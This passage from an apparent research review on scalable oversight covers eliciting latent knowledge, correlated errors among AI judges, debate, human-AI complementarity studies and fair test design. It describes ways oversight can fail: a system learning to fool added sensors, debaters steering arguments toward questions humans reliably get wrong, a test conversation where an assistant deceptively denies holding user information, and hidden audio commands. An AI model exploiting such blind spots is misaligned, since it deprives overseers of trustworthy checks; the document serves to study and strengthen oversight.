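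The first theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that honesty is not guaranteed, but it doesn't give a probability of failure. Real training methods tend to produce some systems rather than others that fit equally well, and nobody knows whether they tend to produce translators. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that use more than behaviour. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023), a later paper with the same name, searches a model's internal activity for patterns that indicate the truth even when its output does not. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* includes another suggestion. A human simulator must give the same answer in two situations that look identical on camera, even if the diamond is present in only one, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. This alone would not be enough, because a reporter might also earn the reward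 by varying its answers for some irrelevant reason.

Even an honest answer can be of little use. Friedl and colleagues define a system as honest if it reports its best guess, which may be wrong. They also assume that the system and the person divide the world into the same variables. But a network that predicts a person's sex from an image of the retina by adding up thousands of faint clues may have nothing to report that matches a doctor's concept of an anatomical difference.

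### Checking without seeing

People can sometimes check a judgement without being able to make it. Like ophthalmologists, Poplin and colleagues could not tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, but they could check it in the patient's records. Records, telescopes and programs that run code make hidden facts observable, and developers can then use those facts in training. Friedl and colleagues doubt that such tools will ever reveal every fact of interest. Christiano and colleagues are wary of relying on more sensors, because a system that searches for outcomes that look good may learn to fool the added sensors too.

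Overseers can also check predictions against later outcomes. If a prediction says a patient will have a heart attack within five years, they can tell by the end of that period whether it was right, regardless of what anyone saw in the scan. Waiting for outcomes is too slow for daily supervision, and it doesn't help when the first failure would be a disaster.

A third possibility is to have other models look for flaws. If one model can detect a flaw that people can't, a model from another company might detect it too, and would have no incentive to hide it. This works only if the second model doesn't share the first one's mistakes.

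### Whether models make good checks on one another

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how far two models share mistakes. Their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), starts from error consistency and changes two things. It takes account of which wrong answer each model prefers, and of how much probability each model gives to every option. For multiple-choice questions,

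observed agreement = average over questions of the sum over options of *p*₁(option) × *p*₂(option)

chance agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities the two models give to an option, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct one. The chance formula describes two models that give these average probabilities to the correct option and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones.

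Two fully confident models might each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right and fail on the same 20. Their error consistency is then 1. If they also choose the same wrong answers, CAPA is 1 too. If they always choose different wrong answers, the observed agreement is 0.80, the chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653, and CAPA falls to 0.42. An overseer would value the second pair more, because their disagreement shows that at least one is wrong.

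Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. They chose 8,707 questions that make sense with or without answer options. They used the multiple-choice versions to measure how similar each of nine judges was to 39 other models. Each judge also marked the models' written answers to the open versions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama had been right more often on the multiple-choice versions, 51% against 41%.

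Much of that correlation could arise because accurate models resemble accurate judges and also deserve higher scores. With accuracy held constant, the correlations were smaller but still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes the likely mechanism. A judge that shares a model's wrong answer marks it right, and a judge that gets a question wrong can't recognise the right answer. In the paper's data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. The underrating is a problem for scalable oversight, where the model under review is supposed to be better than the judge.

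Differences between supervisor and student also seem to help in training. Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of small open models on 15 language tasks. Students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy. Students scored 71.9% on test items that the supervisor got wrong but a strong model trained on correct labels got right, and 42.2% on items where the reverse was true.

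Goel and colleagues attribute the second figure to knowledge passed from the weak model to the strong one. Some of the figure may be due to luck, since Burns and colleagues had made these tasks two-answer choices, and two training runs of the same model differ on some items anyway. Still, the result suggests that the original ceiling was too low. The table gives averages over all training runs.

| | Accuracy |
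|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training | 82.5% |
| Ceiling from correct labels | 86.3% |
| Ceiling including what only the supervisor knew | 89.2% |

By these averages, the student recovered 46% of the gap under the old ceiling and 33% under the new one. If people know things that a stronger model doesn't, experiments that use the old ceiling overstate how much of the available knowledge the training has captured.

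The third and least welcome finding is that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this by sorting 130 models into five bands by accuracy and comparing each with models from other developers in the same band. Harder questions explained little of the trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Kim and colleagues found the same trend with a simpler measure across more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

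Those models are old by now, but the pattern continues in newer ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. To express what this costs, the paper calculates an effective number of judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × average error correlation)

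Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges (3 / 2.12). If the misses of the person and the model in the first illustration were this strongly correlated, they would both miss the same 11% of flaws, which is closer to 15% than to 3%.

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since accurate judges will all disagree with a wrong label. Hossain and colleagues tested this by corrupting up to 10% of the labels for ten older open-weight judges, and the average correlation rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. But those judges already erred on about 37% of items. For judges that err on 8%, a few bad labels could account for much of the overlap in errors.

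Adding weaker models made the group more diverse. The errors of frontier and open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07, and a mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. But the panel's majority vote was right less often than that of the three frontier judges alone (91.5% against 93.3%), because the weaker judges made more mistakes. A different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised grading models and found that the two types tended to err on the same items, though unstated conventions among the human graders might partly explain this.

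People may therefore be valuable as checkers even after models surpass them on average, provided that people and models make different mistakes. A very accurate second model that repeats the first model's mistakes adds less than a mediocre human checker who makes different ones.

### Flaws that neither side sees

When neither people nor models can see a flaw, a second opinion or an honest model doesn't help, because neither side has any knowledge of the flaw to share.

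Agreement between the two sides can hide flaws that both miss. Ecologists estimate how many animals live in an area by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting how many in a later catch are marked. Overseers could estimate the number of flaws in the same way. If a person finds 80 flaws, a model finds 85, and 68 are on both lists, the estimate is 80 × 85 / 68, or 100. The calculation assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. If there were another 20 flaws that neither could detect, the lists would not change and the estimate would still be 100.

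Overseers can still use instruments and later outcomes to find flaws, some of which show up only across many cases. Banerjee and colleagues warn that radiologists could not see a model's racial misdiagnoses in the scans. A hospital could discover this kind of error by comparing diagnoses with what later happened to patients in each racial group, but someone has to think of making the comparison, and the records have to include patients' race.

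### Systematic human error in debate

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to let people judge work they could not check alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers. When one makes a large claim, the other can attack its weakest part, until the dispute narrows to a question small enough for a person to settle. Honesty should then be the best strategy for trained debaters, because a lie needs supporting claims that the opponent can show to be false.

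Debate relies on the person judging it to get right the small question that the argument comes down to. Two debaters might disagree about whether the two squares in the chessboard illusion are printed in the same grey. The question is simple, but people will confidently give the wrong answer. A debater who knows this can steer a much larger argument towards that question.

Asking more people removes only random error. If people judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority of eleven is right 92% of the time, but if each is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 8% of the time. The honest debater needs to ask a different question, such as whether the squares match when a card covers everything around them.

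Recent experiments suggest that the benefit of debate depends on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used disputes about ten scientific and technological discoveries. In one version, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Average accuracy doesn't show whether a judge's remaining errors cluster on one kind of question, which a debater could learn to exploit.

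*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out how a developer might argue that a system trained through debate is safe to use. In *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving, who works at the UK's AI Security Institute, identifies systematic human error as a weak point of that argument and proposes a way to make debate tolerate some of it. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, and that no one knows which ones. In the debate, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may pick up to a share ε of all questions and replace the human answer with any other whenever the debate reaches one of them.

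If Alice's false claim depends on human mistakes, Bob can put those questions in the set and correct the answers. He can also dishonestly overturn correct answers that support a true claim. Alice therefore wins only if her argument holds no matter which ε fraction of the answers Bob overturns. As a result, some true claims will fail because their only support depends on a few questions.

The share ε also depends on which questions are counted. People might err on 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters don't ask normal questions. They may steer almost every dispute toward that 1%, just as training on approval makes hidden flaws common in the second illustration. Developers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but they still have to assume how often people get those questions wrong.

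Bob's set would also be far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. For each question that comes up, a fresh copy of Cliff says whether to reject the human answer. The judge can check that Cliff doesn't reject too many by asking him a random sample of questions. Cliff would have to anticipate a great deal before hearing any of the argument, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid that.

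One reader of the proposal asked how anyone could measure ε, the allowance for human error, when the questions that matter most have no known answers. For some questions, teams of experts with plenty of time could supply better answers to compare against. The developer could also raise ε until the debates stop producing useful results and then lower it slightly. This would find roughly the largest allowance that keeps the debates useful, but it wouldn't measure how often people are wrong.

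## Do people and models catch more errors together?

A person and a model can miss different flaws and still judge no better together than the better of them does alone, because when they disagree, someone has to decide which is right. When the two together do judge better, this is called complementarity. Three recent studies looked for it in tasks similar to an overseer's, such as checking facts and spotting deception.

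### Opportunity, risk and the perfect chooser

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, divide the disagreements into two groups. The opportunity is the share of items that the person gets right and the model gets wrong. The risk is the share that the model gets right and the person gets wrong. A perfect chooser would pick the right answer whenever either of them had it, so

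perfect chooser's accuracy = model's accuracy + opportunity = person's accuracy + risk

The perfect chooser therefore beats the model by the opportunity and beats the person by the risk. Its lead over whichever of them is better is the smaller of these two:

gain over the better source = min(opportunity, risk)

Suppose a model gets 80% of items right, a person gets 70% right, and only the person is right on 5% of all items. The risk, meaning the share of items that only the model gets right, is then 15%. A perfect chooser, who picks the right answer whenever either gives it, scores 85%, five points more than the model alone. If the person practised only on items that the model already gets right, their accuracy could rise to 80% without increasing that five-point gain.

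In practice, a rule called a router selects the person's or the model's answer for each item. Compared with always using the model, a router gains the share of the opportunity it captures and loses the share of the risk it incurs. In this example, even a router that captured the whole opportunity would gain nothing overall if it also sent the person a third of the items in the risk group.

The opportunity can also include lucky guesses. Suppose a network judges sex from retinal photographs with 91% accuracy, and an untrained ophthalmologist guesses. The ophthalmologist will be right on about half of the network's errors, which is an opportunity of 4.5%, so a perfect chooser would score 95.5%. No real router could capture any of this, because nothing distinguishes the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. The perfect chooser's score is therefore an upper limit on what choosing between answers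 can achieve, and an especially generous one when questions have only two possible answers. (It doesn't limit teams that exchange evidence, since they may reach an answer that neither member had alone.)

### Checking facts

The clearest gain so far comes from fact-checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini and had skilled raters label each one accurate or inaccurate. They built an AI checker that searched the web for evidence, and ran it 50 times on each sentence. They took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that gave this verdict as its confidence. The checker was correct on 87.7% of the sentences, while a majority vote of online workers, who could also search the web, was correct on 80.6%.

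Jain and colleagues then used the workers' verdict wherever the checker's confidence was 62% or lower. On these 280 of the 1,918 sentences, the checker was right 60.5% of the time and the workers 71.3%. Using the workers' verdicts there raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%. They picked the 62% cut-off because it did well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

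They also tested nine ways of showing workers the checker's output. Workers who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict together did much better than unaided workers on sentences the checker had judged correctly, but worse on those it had judged wrongly. Showing only search results and quotations avoided this problem. It raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the checker was right. Where the checker was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for unaided workers, a difference that could be due to chance. In a larger round with this evidence-only help, routing reached 91.3%.

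Practice may explain some of the last two points, because workers from earlier rounds could take part in the larger one. Average unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. By then, routing with unaided workers reached 90.3%, and the evidence no longer helped significantly. Workers who saw the checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, were now less accurate than those working alone. Jain and colleagues conclude that complementarity is a "moving target", and that the help people need changes as their skill improves.

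### Two broader tests

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested routing on a wider range of work. Their 1,886 questions came from nine sources and covered expert knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. They excluded one source from the routing tests because their model, GPT-5-mini, answered nearly all of its questions correctly. On the 952 questions set aside for testing, the best routing scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the model alone, a gain of about four questions. They estimated that a study of this size had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the true gain could be zero.

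Shi and colleagues, whose team shares members with the other two, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The items came from eight datasets and included deciding whether a household robot should refuse a task, whether an AI system's message was deceptive, and which of two replies a user had preferred. The human answer to each item was the most common answer among three people. The table gives percentages of items. The risk and the perfect chooser's score in the first row are calculated from the other figures, assuming the published opportunity of 8.9% applies to the test questions.

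| Model | Model alone | People alone | Opportunity | Risk | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (Xu and colleagues) | 68.9 | 49.9 | 8.9 | 27.9 | 77.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Shi and colleagues) | 65.3 | 62.5 | 12.7 | 15.5 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Shi and colleagues) | 63.4 | 62.5 | 13.2 | 14.2 | 76.6 |

A perfect chooser would gain more than 12 points over Sonnet, but the routers that Shi and colleagues tested achieved almost none of that gain. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing, routing averaged 0.3 points below whichever of the people or the model did better on each dataset. That is a demanding baseline, but the average also slightly overstates how well routing worked, because the researchers used whichever routing rule did best on the test items. When they pooled all the test items, choosing the more confident of Sonnet and the unaided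 people raised accuracy from 67.0% to 67.9%. A perfect chooser would have reached 79.1%.

The opportunity for people and models to catch more errors together may well be smaller on everyday work. Shi and colleagues selected datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and their most common reason for rejecting a dataset was that models had almost solved it. None of the three studies used a model that was among the strongest by late 2026.

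### How much the errors overlap

Shi and colleagues' figures for Sonnet also show how often people and the model fail on the same items. They disagree in correctness on 12.7% + 15.5% of items, so both are right or both wrong on the other 71.8%. If their errors were independent, this figure would be 0.625 × 0.653 + 0.375 × 0.347, or 53.8%. Error consistency, the extra agreement as a share of the most there could be, is therefore

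(0.718 − 0.538) / (1 − 0.538) ≈ 0.39

Independent errors would have produced an opportunity of 21.7%, so the overlap removes about two-fifths of it.

Two models' errors overlap more than those of people and models. Shi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's correctness on the test items, compared with 0.41 between people and models. Someone who always picked the correct answer when either model gave it would score 74.9%. Choosing the same way between people and either model would give a score of at least 78.1%. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although they were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall.

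Some of the opportunity may arise because people are more cautious, not because they see something different. On one set of household-robot tasks, people and Sonnet disagreed 66 times, and in 63 of those cases people refused the task and Sonnet accepted it. Refusing was correct in 48 of the 63 cases, and in the other 15 the task was safe. A developer might get much of the same benefit by instructing Sonnet to be stricter, without employing anyone. The disagreements with Gemini are harder to explain by caution, because people refused the task in 34 of 55 cases and accepted it in the other 21.

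### Why confidence is a poor guide to whom to trust

Most routers in these studies use the model's confidence, either stated by the model or measured by how often its repeated answers agree. Researchers often check whether this confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, but calibration is not enough for routing. A model that gave every answer 65% confidence and got 65% right would be perfectly calibrated, but a router could not use its confidence to tell which answers were more likely to be wrong.

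A router needs confidence that is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one 73% of the time, and Gemini's was 68% of the time. On Xu and colleagues' deception questions, the figure for GPT-5-mini was about 50%, which is chance. Rescaling the confidence scores improved their calibration overall but did not reliably improve how well they separated right answers from wrong ones.

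A good warning that the model may be wrong does not mean that people will be right, because some questions are hard for both. The questions on which the models were least confident are examples.

| Low-confidence items | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, 280 sentences | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Xu and colleagues, 122 questions | 37.7% | 35.2% |

Routing helped in the fact-checking study because people were still fairly accurate where the checker struggled. In Xu and colleagues' study, routing sent people questions that they also found difficult. Shi and colleagues found both patterns. When Sonnet's five answers to a question were split, people won most of the disagreements about cultural knowledge (33 to 17), but Sonnet won most of those on a set of reasoning problems (17 to 11).

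Measuring a model's confidence by repeating the question can also miss blind spots, because the model gives the same wrong answer every time and so looks certain. The router is then least likely to show people the items on which they are most useful. On unsafe robot tasks, people could have corrected 39 of Sonnet's errors that the router didn't send them because all five of Sonnet's answers agreed.

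Shi and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.4-mini, use written rules drawn from the earlier study to predict whether a person or an AI system would answer each question better. This did no better on average than using the AI system alone. With Sonnet and with Gemini, this method and routing by agreement missed the same 59% or so of people's corrections in the three datasets on safety and deception, but only 3% or 4% in the other five. Training a router on the internal activity of a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave no consistent gain either.

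### How help can make people repeat a model's mistakes

Since routers had trouble finding the items people got right, Shi and colleagues also tried making people more accurate. In one condition, people saw three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short argument for it. In another, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. The table compares people's accuracy with and without this help.

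| Kind of help | Items the model got wrong | Items the model got right | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points | 62.5% → 61.7% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points | 62.5% → 64.5% |

Overall accuracy barely changed in either case, but with Sonnet's help, the share of all items on which people could correct Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%. People improved mostly on items the model already had right, where a router that kept the model's answer would gain nothing. When Shi and colleagues combined help with routing, most of the improvement disappeared, but Sonnet's help still reduced accuracy by 7.2 points on items that Sonnet got wrong.

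This is over-reliance, in which people accept a model's wrong answer although they would have done better on their own. In one test conversation, for example, an AI assistant gives a user health statistics that assume the user is male, then denies having any information about the user's gender. The dataset labels the denial deceptive, and all three unaided people agreed. Sonnet's help included arguments for both answers. One was that the denial was deceptive because the earlier reply had implied the user was male, and the other was that it wasn't deceptive because the assistant had truthfully said it didn't know. Two of the three people who saw both arguments chose the wrong answer.

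When Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people chose the right one only 11% of the time in the deception dataset and 16% in the dataset on users' preferences. Both kinds of question have two possible answers, so guessing would have done much better. The list did not show which answer Sonnet favoured, so people were not simply following its ranking. Sonnet's argument for the wrong answer may have been more persuasive, or the questions may have led people and Sonnet to make the same mistake.

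On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank, so people mostly reviewed its work instead of supplying what it lacked. Dividing a question into smaller ones can also leave out the main issue. Xu and colleagues describe GPT-5-mini breaking a conversation into questions about its subject, such as gardening advice, but none about whether the AI system in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

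Deference did not cause all the harm. One question asked for a Danish film director whose year of birth fitted several clues. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the three people who worked on the question saw only the smaller questions. Each started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and each chose a different wrong director.

The size of the loss is uncertain. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The models that gave help also had no web search, while those answering alone could search on two of the datasets. Xu and colleagues found no such loss when they showed people two possible answers on low-confidence questions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance.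 But these results suggest that people gained mainly by adopting correct answers, not by catching errors.

Showing people evidence without a verdict seems safer, at least for fact-checking, because they still have to reach their own conclusion. Shi and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to record the person's judgement before showing them any advice. This preserves the original judgement even if the advice changes the person's mind.

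### Evidence from pictures

These three studies use mainly text, and someone who misses a deceptive message has usually read every word of it. The studies therefore test whether people and models differ in judgement, rather than whether they perceive different things in a picture or a scan.

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) studied perception more directly. They distorted 1,200 photographs at four levels of noise and had 145 people sort them into 16 categories, such as bear, oven or boat, and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five convolutional networks, all now old, sorted the same pictures. On some pictures, most of the networks were wrong but all six people who saw them were right, and on others the reverse was true.

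Instead of choosing one answer, Steyvers and colleagues combined the two. Their statistical model weighs a network's score for every category against the person's answer and confidence, then picks the likeliest category. To see when this works, let *h* and *m* be the strength of the person's and the network's evidence, meaning how far the score for the right category tends to exceed the others, relative to the noise. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their scores. Under some simplifying assumptions, the strength of the pair is

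√((*h*² + *m*² − 2*hmρ*) / (1 − *ρ*²))

The same formula applies to two people or two networks. In the experiment, typical correlations were 0.33 between a person and a network, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two networks. If each member of a pair has a strength of 1 alone, a person and a network together have a strength of 1.23, two people 1.11 and two networks 1.08. The mixed pair does best because its members' errors overlap least.

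That advantage disappears if one partner is much weaker. With these correlations, a person and a network outperform two similar networks only if the person's evidence is at least 72% as strong as the network's. They outperform two people only if the network's evidence is at least 79% as strong as the person's. Even if people's and networks' scores were uncorrelated, the person's evidence would have to be at least 41% as strong as the network's for the pair to outperform two networks. Steyvers and colleagues also found gains only when the partners' accuracies were fairly close.

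Confidence was more useful for these pictures than for the text tasks. At the highest noise level, mixed pairs averaged 74.8% accuracy when both the person's and the network's confidence were used, and 67.4% when neither was. The network's scores contributed more than the person's ratings, partly because the scores covered all 16 categories. People and networks may also be able to detect when heavy noise obscures a picture, whereas someone who has misread a transcript may not notice the mistake.

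The result is encouraging for perception, but current models may be too far ahead of people on some tasks, and too far behind on others, for pairing to help. The best models now match or beat people at naming heavily distorted objects, so a person may soon be too weak a partner for that task. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, people were so far ahead at inferring what a scene does not show that a second person would probably help more than a model. An organisation that can tell these two kinds of task apart may do better to give each to whichever is better at it than to pair a person with a model on both.

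### The wider record

Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier cases in which people and algorithms together succeeded at recognising faces, reading medical scans and classifying astronomical images. The average result across many fields is less favourable. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared each combination's performance with that of its better member, measuring the difference in units of the spread in performance (Hedges' *g*).

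| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Combination against the better member, all experiments | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |

The last row shows why the same experiment can count as a success or a failure. People usually do better with AI advice than without it, but *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that they could achieve this by always following a system more accurate than they are. In that case there would be little reason to involve people, other than an ethical or legal one.

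Vaccaro and colleagues describe two experiments that used the same procedure and an AI system with the same accuracy, 73%. People identifying birds in photographs scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI system. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI system, below the AI system's 73% alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

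If so, people will add less as models improve, but this depends on how the work is divided. In more than 95% of the combinations, people made the final decision after seeing the AI system's output, so they could overrule it on every item. Jain and colleagues' checker was more accurate than people, but adding people still helped because they decided only the 280 sentences on which the checker was least confident.

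People may also have had too little chance to learn to tell when the AI system was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same experiments and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants were given the correct answers as they went along. Where the AI system explained its advice, the average effect was −0.31 without this feedback and +0.30 with it. The uncertainty range for the second estimate includes zero, and no experiment varied only the feedback, so the difference may have other causes.

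Overseers could get this feedback by practising on work whose flaws are already known. The lessons will carry over only if the model makes the same kinds of mistake on work that nobody else has checked.

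## How should tests be designed when strengths do not line up?

Organisations can use work with known flaws to test overseers as well as to train them. The test's designer chooses the items and the conditions under which people and models take it, and each choice can favour either people or models.

### Fair conditions

Firestone describes three ways to compare people and machines more fairly. One is to give machines human limits, as Elsayed and colleagues did with their filter that imitates human vision. Firestone suggests doing the same for video games, in which AI players have been able to see the whole map at all times and react faster than any person. Those advantages may explain some of the AI players' strange strategies.

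Tests can also give people a machine's limits, as Zhou and Firestone did by making them choose from a network's labels. Tests of image classifiers often accept an answer if the right label is among the network's top few choices, while people usually give only one answer. Two people looking at Michelangelo's *David* might answer "man" and "marble", although each would have given the other's answer second.

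The third is to use different tasks where identical ones would be unfair, as psychologists do when they reward rats with water and adults with money. In one vision experiment, researchers cropped photographs to the smallest patch that people could recognise. On even smaller patches, people's accuracy fell sharply while networks' accuracy fell gradually. This suggested that only people rely on a few essential parts, but the researchers had chosen the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose them by testing networks, the networks' accuracy fell sharply too.

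These adjustments help show what a system can do, but they can defeat the purpose of a practical test. A hospital that blurred its scans to limit a network to the detail humans can see would learn little about whether people or the network find more tumours. And if people and networks do different tasks, their success rates don't belong in the same row of a competence profile.

Some differences between people and models remain under fair conditions. In an experiment Firestone cites, nine convolutional networks could learn to tell whether two shapes touched, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. People find the second task trivial. They had the same two possible answers as the networks, and sharper eyesight did not explain their advantage. Those networks are old, and current models may do better.

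### Too little credit and too much

In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, Buckner warns of "anthropofabulation", scoring nonhumans against an inflated picture of human ability. For example, researchers have compared children tested on a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees tested by strangers from behind Plexiglas, as if the setting had not helped the children.

Critics similarly object that neural networks need millions of examples, while a child can learn from one. Buckner replies that a child playing with a new toy sees it from many angles. At 10 to 12 images a second, about the rate at which separate pictures start to look like motion, ten minutes of play provides 6,000 to 7,200 views. Buckner puts the total in the tens of thousands, because the brain also replays experiences during sleep. Successive views are nearly identical, so counting each one favors networks,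 but a count of one is far too low. In a test, the remedy is to give real people the same items and measure how closely they agree with one another.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024) also think that researchers give machines too little credit. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, they describe one way this happens, "auxiliary oversight", which means treating every failure as a missing ability when something incidental may have caused it. In one study, people outperformed language models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen gave models a few examples, the models did as well as people or better.

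"Mechanistic chauvinism" means denying that a model has an ability because it uses a different method from people. Millière and Rathkopf hold that the test should be whether the method works on new cases. By that standard, we should judge a retinal network by its accuracy on photographs from other clinics, whatever clues it uses.

The opposite bias is anthropomorphism, where people credit machines with human abilities on little evidence. A model that describes a scan in a radiologist's vocabulary may seem to have examined the scan even if it has not.

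Scoring can also make a comparison unfair. Shi and colleagues used the most common answer in each group of people. On one dataset, they found that leftover data from an earlier stage had given unaided people about seven answers per question, compared with about three for people with AI help. If each person is right 65% of the time on a two-answer question, a majority of three is right 72% of the time and a majority of seven is right 80% of the time. On another dataset, their software discarded 25.8% of unaided people's responses, often because someone had typed "1. TRUE" instead of "1: TRUE". It discarded only 0.08% of responses from people using one of the assisted forms, which restricted what they could type. Shi and colleagues corrected both problems, but either could have been mistaken for a difference in ability.

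### Speech that people cannot transcribe

In 2016, Carlini and colleagues used a speech-recognition program's model of speech to create audio commands that the program understood but people seemed to hear as noise. No listener could write down the commands.

In *Can You Hear Me Now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2022) made new clips by the same method. People who heard the clips once transcribed 0.6% of them correctly, and another group, who could replay them, transcribed none correctly. For clear computer speech, the figures were 97% and 99.1%. Lepori and Firestone then ran five experiments with easier ways of answering, each with 100 new participants. Guessing would give 50% in all of them.

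| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Pick the speech from two clips, one of them played backwards | 70.6% |
| Say whether a single clip is speech | 62.2% |
| Choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| The same, with one hearing before seeing the two choices | 69.8% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum | 64.6% |

The backward clips had the same length, loudness and pitch as the forward ones, so people could not have relied on those cues. They might still have noticed that reversed sounds start and stop unnaturally, but that would not help them finish "It is no use crying over spilled". The sums were a stricter test, since mishearing a single word usually changes the answer. Someone who caught only the word "minus" could still make a good guess by picking the smaller number, so Lepori and Firestone also looked at the trials where that strategy would fail, and people got 67.8%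 of them right.

If people either understood a sum or guessed, a score of 64.6% means they understood about 29% of the sums. The program still had a large lead, because it could transcribe the clips when it received them as files. However, Carlini and colleagues' method tailors the sounds to that program, so another speech recogniser might have done no better than people.

The format of the question affects the score even if hearing stays the same. Under the standard model of detection, someone who scores 62.2% on single clips would score about 67% when choosing between two, which accounts for more than half of the difference between the first two rows. A test of single clips is closer to what a phone owner faces when trying to notice a hidden command. People labelled 63% of the speech clips as speech, but also 38.5% of the backward ones, so an owner who relied on this ability might have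 many false alarms.

Language models can also have abilities that their answers don't show. Asking a model which of two sentences is better English tests its understanding of the question as well as its grammar. Hu and Frank instead compared the probabilities that models gave to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". This method often revealed more grammatical ability than asking did. A fair comparison of people and models therefore needs equally sensitive tests for both. Letting people choose between two answers while requiring models to explain theirs would favour the people.

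### Keeping the items that models fail

Suppose a person and a model each get 70% of 1,000 items right, and their errors are independent. A tester who keeps only the 300 items the model got wrong will report 70% for the person and 0% for the model. Keeping only the items the person got wrong would reverse the scores.

Testing a new model on the same 300 items does not remove the bias, because models share mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that errors correlate at 0.56 between models, and Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between people and models. At those correlations, a second model that gets 70% of all the items right would get about 31% of the 300 right, while a person with the same overall accuracy would get about 41%. The tester would report that the person was ten points better, even though the two are equally accurate overall.

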